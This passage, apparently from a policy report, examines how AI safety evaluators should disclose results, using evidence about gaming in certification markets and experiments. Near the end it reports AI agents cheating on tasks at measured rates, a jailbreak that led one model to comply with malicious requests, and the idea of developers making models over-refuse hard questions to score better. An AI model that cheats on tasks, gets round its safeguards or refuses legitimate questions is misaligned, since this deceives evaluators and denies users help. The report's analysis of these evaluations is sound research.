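The simulation is therefore weak evidence about incentives. Keeping benchmarks private changed how the evaluator scored the models much more than it changed what companies built. Under fixed rules, companies could not see which benchmarks were private, so they could not respond to uncertainty by broadening their work, as Truong and colleagues' theory predicts they would. The language model had this information, but the researchers never suggested in its instructions that it target the private tests, and they did not repeat the rescoring for its runs. Companies in the simulation could also only choose which abilities to improve, with no separate way to game a test.

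Which gaps widen depends on choices the researchers made by hand, including which abilities gain weight in each private version. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the gap in Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened under fixed rules. When they counted only customers who care mostly about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. The simulation still gives evaluators a practical reason to check that their private items reward the same abilities as the test they describe to the public.

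The same researchers also simulated capture by letting the evaluator earn money from the companies it tested. Companies could pay to submit up to ten versions of a model per round and keep the best score. Paying companies also learned early what new private benchmarks would reward. In two runs with language models, the average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was wider by 0.011 and 0.008 than in matching runs without these payments. One company gained about 8 percentage points of market share on average while reducing the share of its budget spent on safety.

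Two runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the researchers had removed the usual reporting delay, which maximized the effect of score inflation. Competition also differed between the two versions. Market concentration fell in both runs with language models but rose on average in 30 runs with fixed rules, although that rise could easily have been due to chance.

### When people can work or game

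Experiments with people can directly measure how much real work gaming displaces. In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019) had 224 students at an American university do the tedious task of adding up tables of 36 numbers. The students worked in groups of four for two ten-minute periods. Each correct table added 40 cents to the group's output, and each mistake usually subtracted 20 cents.

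Half of the students also had a "boost" button. Pressing it froze their screen for 30 seconds and added 40 cents to their recorded performance without producing anything. In some groups, each student received a share of the group's output in proportion to recorded performance, while in others each received a quarter of it. Students earned $13.40 on average, including $7 for attending. The table shows how students with the button used it.

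| | Paid by recorded performance | Equal pay |
|---|---|---|
| Students who gamed in a given period | 92.9% | 33.3% |
| Working time spent on gaming | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Average exaggeration of output | 170.6% | 15.5% |

When pay depended on recorded performance, groups with the button produced 26.3 percent less than groups without it. About half of this loss came from time spent on gaming. Corgnet and colleagues attribute the rest to weaker incentives, because an extra dollar of real output raised a student's pay by a dollar without the button but by only 58 cents with it. Among groups with the button, those with equal pay produced 28.7 percent more than those paid by recorded performance.

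Pay by recorded performance resembles publishing exact scores to an audience that takes them at face value, while equal pay resembles publishing no individual results. But the experiment doesn't show that an evaluator should publish nothing. Equal pay still gave each student a quarter of any extra output, whereas a developer with a secret result might earn nothing from making its model safer. The students also worked hard almost regardless of how they were paid. Without the button, output was only slightly higher under pay by recorded performance, and the difference was not statistically significant. Weak incentives therefore did little to reduce the students' real effort, but they may have a larger effect on a company deciding whether to fund an expensive safeguard.

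Students who were better at adding gamed less, presumably because their working time was worth more. This differs from the theory in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, where agents already close to acceptance prefer to manipulate. Students with higher scores on a test of reflective thinking gamed more and produced less, even though such students produced more without the button.

In a second experiment, each group had three workers and a manager who could watch their recorded output. The manager either chose how to divide 60 percent of the group's output among the workers or had to pay them equally. Each session had five ten-minute periods, and participants earned $25.10 on average. Workers could now choose how much to exaggerate, but managers could see the group's true total and might notice implausible claims.

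Monitoring seems to have reduced gaming. When managers set the pay, 55 percent of workers gamed in a given period and they spent 4.6 percent of their time on it, about a third as much as under performance pay in the first experiment. Workers who exaggerated by the smallest possible amount earned more, but those who exaggerated by more earned less. Managers also based pay less on recorded output when gaming was possible, much as Frankel and Kartik advise for scores that people can manipulate. Gaming still significantly reduced output. An AI evaluator that looks for implausible scores might likewise stop blatant gaming but leave companies a reason to inflate their results slightly.

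### Keeping the scoring rule secret

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested secrecy directly in a field experiment. An app recorded how 1,557 participants in Nairobi used their own smartphones. In some weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to anyone whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner. The average weekly payout was about $3. Some participants knew only the target, while others saw the exact formula and had a calculator that showed what each change in behaviour would earn.

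The researchers compared an ordinary formula with one that gave less weight to behaviour that people could easily change. To design the second formula, they first paid participants to change one behaviour at a time and measured the response. Sending more texts was easy, for example, so the second formula gave outgoing texts only about a quarter of their usual weight when predicting income. The table shows the typical error across three targets: income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

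| Formula | Error when secret | Error when revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Revealing the ordinary formula increased its error by 23 percent, while revealing the adjusted formula increased its error by 13 percent. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that openness increases error by no more than 8 percent, because they compare the adjusted formula when revealed with the ordinary one when secret. Each figure in the table is based on 216 to 252 weekly observations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

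People who did not know the formula often guessed wrongly about what it rewarded. Those trying to look like high earners made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts, although the formula rewarded calls and penalised texts. People who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these changes is clearly different from zero, but their directions suggest why secrecy helped.

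The experiment also supports the assumption in Frankel and Kartik's model that some people are much better at gaming than others. The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th. They also asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how easily participants could change each behaviour. These people overestimated how easy gaming was, but their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty. An AI evaluator could similarly ask outside engineers which of its measures would be easiest to inflate, and give those less weight.

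Participants could respond only by gaming, because making more calls does not raise anyone's income. The experiment therefore cannot show whether secrecy leads people to do more real work or discourages them, which is the question in Lazear's model. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) come closer in a series of laboratory and field experiments on pay. Standard theory predicts that workers paid by quantity will neglect quality, but they found that such pay can improve both. Their explanation is that workers do not know how well an employer can monitor them, and take payment by quantity as a sign that it monitors well. This supports Truong and colleagues' idea that uncertainty about what an evaluator can observe may broaden effort. The support is indirect because the experiments varied pay, not the secrecy of a test.

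### How sellers and buyers respond to labels

A label's effect on product quality also depends on how buyers interpret it. In *Market and welfare effects of quality misperception in food labels*, Scott paired students at an American university as sellers in 16 sessions in September 2020. One seller in each pair chose a high quality level, the other chose a low one, and both then set prices. Higher quality cost more to produce. In some sessions, computer-simulated buyers perceived the labelled quality correctly, while in others they overvalued or undervalued one of the two products. Students earned $16.92 on average for an hour, including a $5 attendance fee.

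| Buyers' error | Predicted change, high-quality seller | Observed change | Predicted change, low-quality seller | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvalue the high-quality product by 50% | +12.5 | +3.0 | +0.8 | Not significant |
| Undervalue it by 20% | −5.5 | −5.8 | −0.8 | Not significant |
| Overvalue the low-quality product by 30% | −0.9 | −3.1 | +0.3 | Not significant |
| Undervalue it by 35% | +0.4 | Not significant | −1.1 | −1.5 |

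When buyers undervalued their product, high-quality sellers reduced quality about as much as theory predicted. When buyers overvalued it, they raised quality by only a quarter of the predicted amount, partly because they already offered more quality than predicted when buyers made no errors. If AI companies behaved similarly, safety would fall more when an audience gave too little credit for a high safety score than it would rise when the audience gave too much. However, Scott's sellers could not game the label, and a calculator showed them how each choice would affect their profit.

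Scott also describes a 2002 experiment by Cason and Gangadharan that compared certified green labels with sellers' unverified claims and with reputation. The number of green products rose only when certification was available, even though sellers had to pay for it.

Labels can be wrong as well as misunderstood. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, ran markets with 152 students in Vietnam, who played as buyers or sellers for 20 or 24 rounds in most sessions. The computer drew each product's quality at random, from either 50 to 100 or 80 to 100. Sellers had no certification, accurate certification, or noisy certification that was reliable between 50 and 90 percent of the time and otherwise gave a random result. They paid for each certificate and could hide the result. Students earned about $2.25 on average for 75 minutes, more than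 a typical student job paid.

Sellers in the experiment earned more under noisy certification than under accurate certification, although theory predicts the opposite if buyers care only about expected value. The difference was about 5 percent when quality ranged from 50 to 100 (44.83 against 42.61 per round), but 40 percent when it ranged from 80 to 100 (64.06 against 45.82). When two products are similar, accurate labels force sellers to compete on price, while noisy labels let them charge more by making the products look different. Buyers earned significantly less under noisy certification.

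This suggests that AI companies with similar models might prefer an unreliable evaluator even if none of them expects to be favoured. That would add to the pressure towards lax evaluators that Farhi and colleagues describe. Because quality was random, the experiment does not show whether noise would also make companies invest less in safety.

Shapiro and Vu's buyers also reacted to missing results. When quality ranged from 50 to 100 and neither seller disclosed a certificate, buyers bought less often than in markets where no certificates existed. They therefore treated silence as bad news, which is an assumption of the theory of unravelling. When the lowest quality was 80, more than 90 percent of buyers bought with or without a certificate. A public that believes all AI models are reasonably safe might likewise ignore a company's refusal to be tested.

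### The missing experiment

Corgnet and colleagues let people choose between real work and gaming, but varied their pay rather than what an evaluator disclosed. The other main experiments leave out real work, gaming, or both.

| Experiment | Could subjects improve quality? | Could they game the measure? | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corgnet and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Pay, and whether gaming was possible |
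| Björkegren and colleagues | No | Yes | The formula and its secrecy |
| Scott | Yes | No | Buyers' perception of quality |
| Shapiro and Vu | No | No | Availability and accuracy of certificates |

None of these experiments compares exact scores with grades or a pass mark, so they do not test the theory's central claims about pooling. They also do not examine whether publishing failed attempts makes people improve their work or avoid the test, or whether a diagnosis leads them to repair a fault or hide it.

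Researchers could test pooling with a small change to Corgnet and colleagues' task. Workers would again choose between adding up tables and pressing the boost button. Other participants would act as customers and decide what to pay each worker after seeing an exact score, a grade or a pass/fail result. Customers would earn money only from real output, giving them a reason to discount scores they suspected were inflated. Students adding up numbers would still be a poor substitute for AI companies, which have specialist staff, months to study a test and far more money at stake.

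## Field evidence from other certified markets

Firms with specialist staff and a lot of money at stake already compete for certificates in many markets. When a certifier changes its rules, economists can compare the sellers or places that the change affected most with those it affected least. These studies usually measure quality better than they measure gaming, because firms try to hide gaming. None of them concerns AI, so every lesson for AI evaluators is an inference.

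### Raising the bar

eBay used to give a "Powerseller" badge to sellers with enough sales and at least 98 percent positive feedback. In September 2009 it introduced a stricter "Top Rated Seller" badge, which also capped poor ratings and disputes, in most cases at 0.5 percent of transactions. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 percent to 4 percent.

The new rule applied everywhere but was harder to meet in some product categories than in others. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) applied the rule to sellers' records from the month before the change. In some categories fewer than 10 percent of badged sellers would have lost the badge, and in others as many as 50 percent. The researchers then compared how roughly 400 categories developed. They measured quality as the share of all transactions, including those without feedback, that received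 positive feedback, because buyers who leave no feedback are often unhappy.

In categories where an extra 10 percent of badged sellers lost the badge, about 1.2 percent more sellers entered in the first three months, and entrants' average quality was 0.64 percentage points higher. The effect on entry disappeared after six months, but entrants' quality was still about 0.4 points higher in the second half of the year.

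*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the study, found a split that the average doesn't show: the best entrants were better than before and the worst were worse. The paper's model explains why. Suppose equal numbers of sellers offer quality of 1, 2 and 3, and buyers pay the average quality of all sellers with the same label. If the badge requires a quality of 2, sellers with a badge earn 2.5 and the others earn 1. If the requirement rises to 3 and no seller changes its quality, sellers with a badge earn 3 and the others earn 1.5. The worst sellers gain because they now share a label with the middling sellers that lost their badge.

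A middling seller's income falls from 2.5 to 1.5 in this example, so it has a strong reason to improve. On eBay, however, the only existing sellers whose quality clearly rose were those that lost the badge and won it back within three months. So much of the overall improvement came from a change in which sellers entered the market, not from existing sellers working harder. Hui and colleagues roughly estimate that consumers gained 2 percent, and the American Economic Association reports that most of the gain was in categories with more complaints.

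The new badge also brought a 20 percent discount on eBay's fees and a higher position in search results, so sellers may have been responding to those benefits as well as to the badge itself. The study did not look for gaming.

The entry of worse sellers is the more important finding for an AI evaluator, because the least safe models may do most of the harm. If the evaluator raises the standard for its only label, a developer with a dangerous model can point out that many respectable companies also lack it. The evaluator could prevent this by keeping a separate minimum standard and naming the models that fail it.

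### Adding a grade

eBay later ran a field experiment that added a tier between its top badge and no badge. The new tier was less demanding and depended less on a seller's past record. Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, found that it increased demand for good young sellers, led them to provide better quality and made them more likely to earn the top badge eventually. This fits Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument that a silver label can attract sellers without a reputation.

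The extra tier also gave established sellers an easier option. Some of those that found it hard to keep up the effort for the top badge worked less hard and took the new one instead. Whether total effort in each market rose or fell depended on how much weight the certificate gave to past performance.

An AI evaluator that added a second, lower grade might therefore help start-ups improve but let large companies relax their safety efforts. Since large companies' models have the most users, the loss in safety could outweigh the gain even if more companies improved than relaxed. The evaluator could reduce this risk by offering the lower grade only to developers that have never held the higher one.

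### Changing what the certificate measures

eBay's badge originally depended partly on buyers' opinions. A seller could have problems with at most 2 percent of transactions, and problems included poor feedback, low ratings and complaints. In February 2016, eBay dropped most of these and began to measure what sellers did. The new limits were 0.5 percent for cancellations and unresolved complaints where the seller was at fault, and 5 percent for late deliveries according to tracking data. This resembles a move from the output tests in Camboni and Carnehl's model towards input tests.

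Buyers' opinions had made the badge partly a matter of luck. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) illustrates this with sellers who never make a mistake but sometimes get an unfair complaint. If 1 percent of buyers complain unfairly, a perfect seller with 20 orders stays within the 2 percent limit 82 percent of the time, while one with 2,000 orders almost always does. If 3 percent complain, the small seller still stays within the limit 54 percent of the time, but the large one almost never does. A short AI safety test would have the same weakness, since a few wrongly marked answers could decide the result.

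Before the change, sellers' performance varied more in categories with critical buyers. Hui and colleagues attribute this to some sellers doing extra work to make up for unfair complaints while others gave up. Clearer rules could encourage the sellers who gave up, but could also let the others do less.

Hui and colleagues followed 380,978 eBay sellers in 336 markets and found that all but the smallest sellers improved on eBay's new measures. The largest improvement came in the month after eBay announced the change, well before it took effect. But sellers also seem to have moved towards the limits from both sides. Those that had been delivering late too often became more punctual, while those that had been comfortably within the limit became less punctual.

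For a more precise estimate, the researchers compared sellers just over the limit (5 to 6 percent of deliveries late) with sellers just under it (4 to 5 percent). After the new rule took effect, the first group's late-delivery rate fell by about 0.76 percentage points relative to the second group's. Both groups already met the limit on cancellations and complaints, and the gap between them on that measure did not change significantly. The theory predicts this behaviour for a pass mark when sellers control their results closely.

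Sellers did not appear to neglect what the badge no longer measured, such as describing items accurately. Hui and colleagues found no systematic change in how often buyers reported wrongly described or missing items, or in the share of positive feedback. But the data end six months after the change, and buyers could still see each seller's feedback score, which gave sellers a reason to keep customers happy. An AI evaluator that replaced behavioural tests with checks on safety procedures would be wise to keep publishing the behavioural results too.

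In the published version of the study, Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) report that buyers valued the badge more, and were more likely to return to eBay, in markets where the new measures better matched buyers' experience. Sales also seem to have shifted towards large sellers. Interviewed by Sifat and Alam for *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), the researchers suggest certifying individual listings so that small sellers do not need a long record. For AI, this would mean certifying each model instead of its developer. The researchers also advise marketplaces to watch continuously for declines in whatever the badge leaves out.

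According to the interview, fewer than 1 percent of eBay buyers looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages. If an AI evaluator publishes a simple label and a long report, most consumers will probably see only the label, although insurers and large customers have more reason to read the report.

### A pass mark that rises over time

Energy Star, the American government's voluntary label for efficient products, shows how manufacturers respond when a certifier keeps raising its standard. To earn the label before 2004, a refrigerator had to use 10 percent less electricity than the legal maximum. The requirement rose to 15 percent in 2004 and 20 percent in 2008.

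*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found that most refrigerators on sale between 2003 and 2010 either just met the legal minimum for efficiency or just met the Energy Star requirement. When the government announced a stricter requirement, usually a year ahead, manufacturers responded within the same year by introducing models that met it. They also withdrew models that lost the label. The label therefore seems to have improved efficiency, but few models exceeded the current requirement unless a stricter one was coming.

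Manufacturers had a good reason to stop there. Houde estimates that the label let them charge 1 to 6 percent more, and some consumers would pay far more for the label than the electricity savings were worth. These buyers would not have rewarded further savings.

American refrigerators also carry a mandatory label with an exact estimate of running costs. Houde found that some consumers relied on the running costs, some looked only for the Energy Star label, and many ignored both. This helps to explain a surprising result in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018), where removing Energy Star in a simulation raised the average efficiency of the models on offer. Manufacturers offered more refrigerators that only just met the legal minimum, but they also offered some that were far more efficient than Energy Star required, and the second effect was larger.

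Of these cases, this one comes closest to comparing a pass mark with exact disclosure. It favours exact disclosure, but only because enough consumers paid attention to running costs. The result also comes from an economic model fitted to sales data, not from a market that dropped the label. If few customers would read exact safety scores for AI models, removing a simple label could reduce safety.

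Manufacturers could also earn the label without saving as much electricity as buyers might think. The requirement varied with a refrigerator's size, the position of its freezer and whether it had an ice maker, so a large model with the label could use more electricity than a small one without it. Until 2010, manufacturers could usually certify products by sending the government a list of those that qualified. After an official investigation found the programme too lenient, the government moved towards independent testing, which manufacturers opposed as burdensome.

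### Public grades for restaurants

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants below 70 received a card with their exact score. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurant inspections before and after hygiene grades were introduced, and cities that made display compulsory with those that left it voluntary. They adjusted for two changes in how inspectors calculated scores. Compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points on average and voluntary display by 3.3 points. Before the grades, a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 percent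 for restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent for those with a B, and fell by 1 percent for those with a C.

Jin and Leslie do not treat the similar effects of voluntary and compulsory display as strong evidence of unravelling, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory soon, as it did in most of those cities.

Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more generous. To check whether hygiene had improved, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food poisoning, which fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 places worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited this result in 61 percent of the adoption debates that later researchers identified.

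The result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, and much of the later decline was probably a return to normal. The original method showed the same supposed benefit in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. Correcting the statistical model also removed the effect.

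Jin and Leslie (2019) reply that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California. They accept that admissions did not fall significantly compared with the rest of southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern without assuming that grades affected restaurants that never received one. The evidence that fewer people became ill is weak, but Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so the evidence that restaurants and customers responded to the grades still stands.

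Data from New York City provide some support for a health benefit. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after the city introduced restaurant letter grades, salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. This comparison also involves a single city, so another local change could have caused the fall.

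### Inspectors who help firms over the line

Inspectors in Los Angeles gave suspiciously many restaurants a score of exactly 90, the lowest that earns an A. For some violations, they could deduct two or four points, depending on severity. *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, 2016) explains the county's response, a new rule that took off three more points if an inspector found two or more major violations.

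The rule gave inspectors a new reason to be lenient. A restaurant with two four-point violations would previously have scored 92 and received an A. Under the new rule it would score 89 and receive a B. If the inspector recorded one of the violations as minor, the restaurant would score 94 and keep its A. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, compared similar inspections and found that inspectors became 46 percent more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the new rule put the grade at risk. The inspectors who responded most to the grade otherwise seemed stricter, so the county could not have solved the problem by dismissing the most lenient.

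*Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior* (Makofske, 2022) provides even clearer evidence from Las Vegas, where restaurants receive penalty points and need ten or fewer for an A. Until 2013, each minor violation added one point. After that, inspectors still recorded minor violations, but these no longer added points. The paper uses the later inspections to estimate how many minor violations inspectors had left out when grades were at stake. It estimates that they left out nearly 40 percent when a restaurant already had eight to ten points from more serious violations, and about 90 percent when it had exactly ten, so that a single minor violation would have meant a B and a fine.

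Here the people doing the testing distorted the results, and AI evaluators face a similar temptation. Makofske suggests publishing the numerical score beside the letter grade, which would make one extra point matter less. Automatic scoring would also help, though a person often has to decide whether an AI model's answer is dangerous. An evaluator could ask people who do not know the model's total score to mark these answers.

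Numerical scores alone may work less well than letter grades. *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* links letter grades with fewer outbreaks and numerical scores with more, perhaps because customers find scores harder to interpret. But the study compares places that chose their own systems, and it had few survey responses, so it is not good evidence that scores cause outbreaks.

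### Report cards and the choice of patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery. A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better or by avoiding patients who are likely to die. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 healthier patients, of whom 2 percent die, and 50 sicker patients, of whom 10 percent die. The overall death rate is 4.7 percent. If the surgeon turns away half of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 3.6 percent, although the surgery is no better. Statisticians can adjust for how ill patients are, but surgeons often know more about a patient than the records show.

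A 2003 study by Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in the two states with report cards to those elsewhere. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led surgeons and hospitals to select healthier patients. Overall, care became more expensive and sicker patients did worse. Ho and colleagues cite the study as evidence that disclosure can reduce welfare. They also mention two cases where the effects were modest. Report cards for nursing homes changed patients' choices only slightly, and school grades affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades were so erratic.

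An AI developer could similarly avoid difficult cases by making its model refuse hard questions about medicine or computer security. The model would give fewer dangerous answers but would also be less useful to people with legitimate needs. An evaluator can discourage this by testing whether the model still answers harmless questions on the same subjects.

### When manufacturers know the test

In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers redesigned many vehicles to score better. The institute later estimated that drivers of vehicles with the top rating were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with the lowest rating. This comparison suggests that the ratings measured real differences in protection, though it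 does not prove that the test caused the whole 12 percent difference.

The institute then checked whether the improvements extended to the side it did not test. In 2016, it crash-tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that all had the top rating on the driver's side. Only one protected the passenger well enough to earn the same rating. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year, and 10 of the first 13 cars it rated did well.

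The safety gains for drivers were real, but carmakers had specialised in what the institute measured, as developers do in Truong and colleagues' model of a fixed public test. The institute could detect this because it changed one feature of the test and kept the rest the same. An AI evaluator could do the same, for example by translating its requests into another language and comparing the failure rates.

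Fuel economy tests in Europe produced much less real improvement than official figures showed. Carmakers knew the exact sequence of speeds and conditions, and could prepare cars specially for the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official figures with records of drivers' fuel use. New cars used about 9 percent more fuel than their official figures in 2001 and 42 percent more in 2015. Over that period, official carbon dioxide emissions fell 30 percent, from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre. Adjusted for the gap, they fell only 8 percent, from about 185 to 170 grams.

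The European Union began to replace the test with a more realistic one in 2017. The council found that the gap for new German cars fell to about 8 percent under the new test in 2018 but had grown to about 14 percent by 2022. The benefit of the better test therefore began to shrink within a few years. An AI evaluator would need to renew its tests much more often, because developers release new models every few months.

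The two cases differ in how hard it was to improve the test result without improving the product. A carmaker can hardly do well in a crash test without strengthening the car, but it can lower measured fuel use by fitting better tyres to the test vehicle. AI tests that use a fixed set of questions are probably more like the fuel test, since developers can train their models on similar questions.

### Publishing the test itself

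American bank regulators have spent years debating how much to reveal about the tests they give banks. Each year, the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and uses the result to decide how much capital they must hold. It has long published the scenario and each bank's results, but not the full models that connect them, because it worried that banks would otherwise choose assets whose losses the models underestimated.

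Banks could learn much about the test without seeing the models. In a 2015 study, Glasserman and Tangirala found that banks' estimated losses in the 2013 test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test. They argued that the public learns less from such predictable results. The banks' learning resembles leakage, except that it came from the results of a stable test rather than from seeing its questions.

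In April 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed averaging banks' stress-test results over two years to make their capital requirements less volatile. In October, it proposed publishing its models in full and inviting comments on major model changes and each year's scenarios before using them. Supporters wanted the public to be able to find errors and hold the regulator to account. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who voted against the October proposal, warned that it would make the test weaker and easier to game. In February 2026, the board decided to keep banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could first revise the models in response to comments.

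These changes are too recent to show how banks will respond, but an older case suggests what can go wrong. In 2001, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee American mortgages, published its entire stress-test model. Both companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government rescued them in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen found in a 2015 study that the regulator had never updated the model's estimates of how many borrowers would default and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. A secret model with the same faults would also have failed, but publication let the companies see which risks the model underestimated, and it did not lead anyone to correct the faults in time.

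This is a reason to doubt that openness alone will keep an AI evaluator's test up to date. An evaluator that publishes its method also needs an obligation to revise it and someone with a reason to look for mistakes. It could publish a full account of each test after retiring it, which would let outsiders check its work without helping developers prepare for the next test.

### How AI differs from these markets

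The table compares the cases by what each certifier did. "Gaming" here includes conduct by firms or inspectors that followed the rules but undermined the rules' purpose.

| Policy | Effect on quality | Gaming found |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter badge (eBay, 2009) | Better entrants on average, but the worst were worse | Not studied |
| Extra tier (eBay) | Good young sellers improved; some established ones cut effort | None reported |
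| Conduct measured instead of opinions (eBay, 2016) | Most sellers improved on the new measures | Good sellers slipped towards the limit |
| Rising pass mark (Energy Star) | Manufacturers met each new standard; few exceeded it | Lenient certification before 2010 |
| Public letter grades (restaurants) | Scores rose; effect on illness uncertain | Inspectors overlooked or played down violations |
| Public death rates (heart surgery) | Worse outcomes for sicker patients | Hospitals selected healthier patients |
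| Known crash test | Better protection for drivers | Weaker protection on the untested side |
| Known fuel test | Small real improvement | Large gap between test and road |
| Published stress-test model (Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac) | Did not prevent collapse | Possible, but not proven |

AI has few leading developers, whereas eBay has hundreds of thousands of sellers. A badge can improve eBay by attracting better sellers, but few new companies can afford to build a leading AI model. An AI evaluator must therefore rely more on changing what existing developers do, and in the eBay study of 2009, only a small group of existing sellers changed their behavior. With so few companies, researchers will also struggle to separate the effect of a disclosure policy from the effects of other events in the same year.

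AI models also change much faster than refrigerators or restaurants. eBay judged many sellers on a year of transactions, and Energy Star kept the same requirement for refrigerators for four years or more. An AI standard fixed for that long would probably become too easy, and a company's record over the past year would describe models it had already replaced. But AI developers can retrain a model within weeks, so they may respond to a new standard sooner than manufacturers did.

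The most serious harms from AI may be rare, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy has improved safety or only test results. Ho and colleagues faced this problem with food poisoning. They had planned to use hospital admissions to judge a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, but admissions varied so much by chance that the trial could easily have missed even a 20 percent fall. An evaluator that waited for AI catastrophes to decline would have far less data, and would be learning from disasters it was supposed to prevent. It could instead count frequent, less serious failures in deployed models, or regularly test something that developers did not expect, as the crash testers did.

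## What AI evaluators disclose and how developers have responded

AI evaluators already use most of the disclosure policies that economists have modelled. How much they publish depends largely on how they get access to the models. Evaluators that test models anyone can use tend to publish exact scores or grades, while those that work inside a company publish written judgments. The company usually has some control over the evidence included in those judgments.

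### Scores and grades from outside

Gray Swan, a security start-up, publishes exact scores. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent). A customer would learn little about either Google model from a single grade for the company, because their rates differ so much. It is too early to know whether developers respond to the tracker.

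MLCommons publishes safety grades for AI models. The first version of its general safety benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), compares each model with a reference system. A model is "Good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference, "Very Good" if it gives fewer than that, and "Fair" or "Poor" if it gives more than that. "Excellent" requires fewer than one unsafe answer in a thousand.

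Each of these grades covers a wide range of results. If the reference system answers 4 percent of prompts unsafely, a developer that reduces its model's rate from 5.9 to 2.1 percent stays at "Good", while a further reduction to 1.9 percent earns "Very Good". To reach "Excellent", the developer must then reduce the rate about twentyfold. The grade therefore doesn't reflect most of the improvements that developers of safer models could realistically make. No model earned "Excellent" when MLCommons launched the benchmark in December 2024.

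Government institutes have varied in whether they name the models they test. In May 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published test results for five leading models but identified them only by colours. The results showed the public how easily safeguards failed in general, but customers could not tell which model was safest and favour it. Later that year, the British institute and its American counterpart published reports that named the models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had let them test before release.

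In September 2025 the American body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a much harsher report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not need the company's consent. This fits Harbaugh and Rasmusen's finding that evaluators publish finer results when they don't depend on the tested party. The American government may also have wanted to publicise a Chinese rival's faults.

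Developers, by contrast, set the timetable for testing before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the British institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three levels of evaluator access. An evaluator at the lowest level can only send requests and read the answers, while one at the highest can inspect and retrain the model. Short tests with little access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, so a report that found no problem means little unless it states what access the evaluator had.

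Some organisations rate companies instead of models, mainly by reading what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to give companies letter grades. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by university researchers, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models and how people use them.

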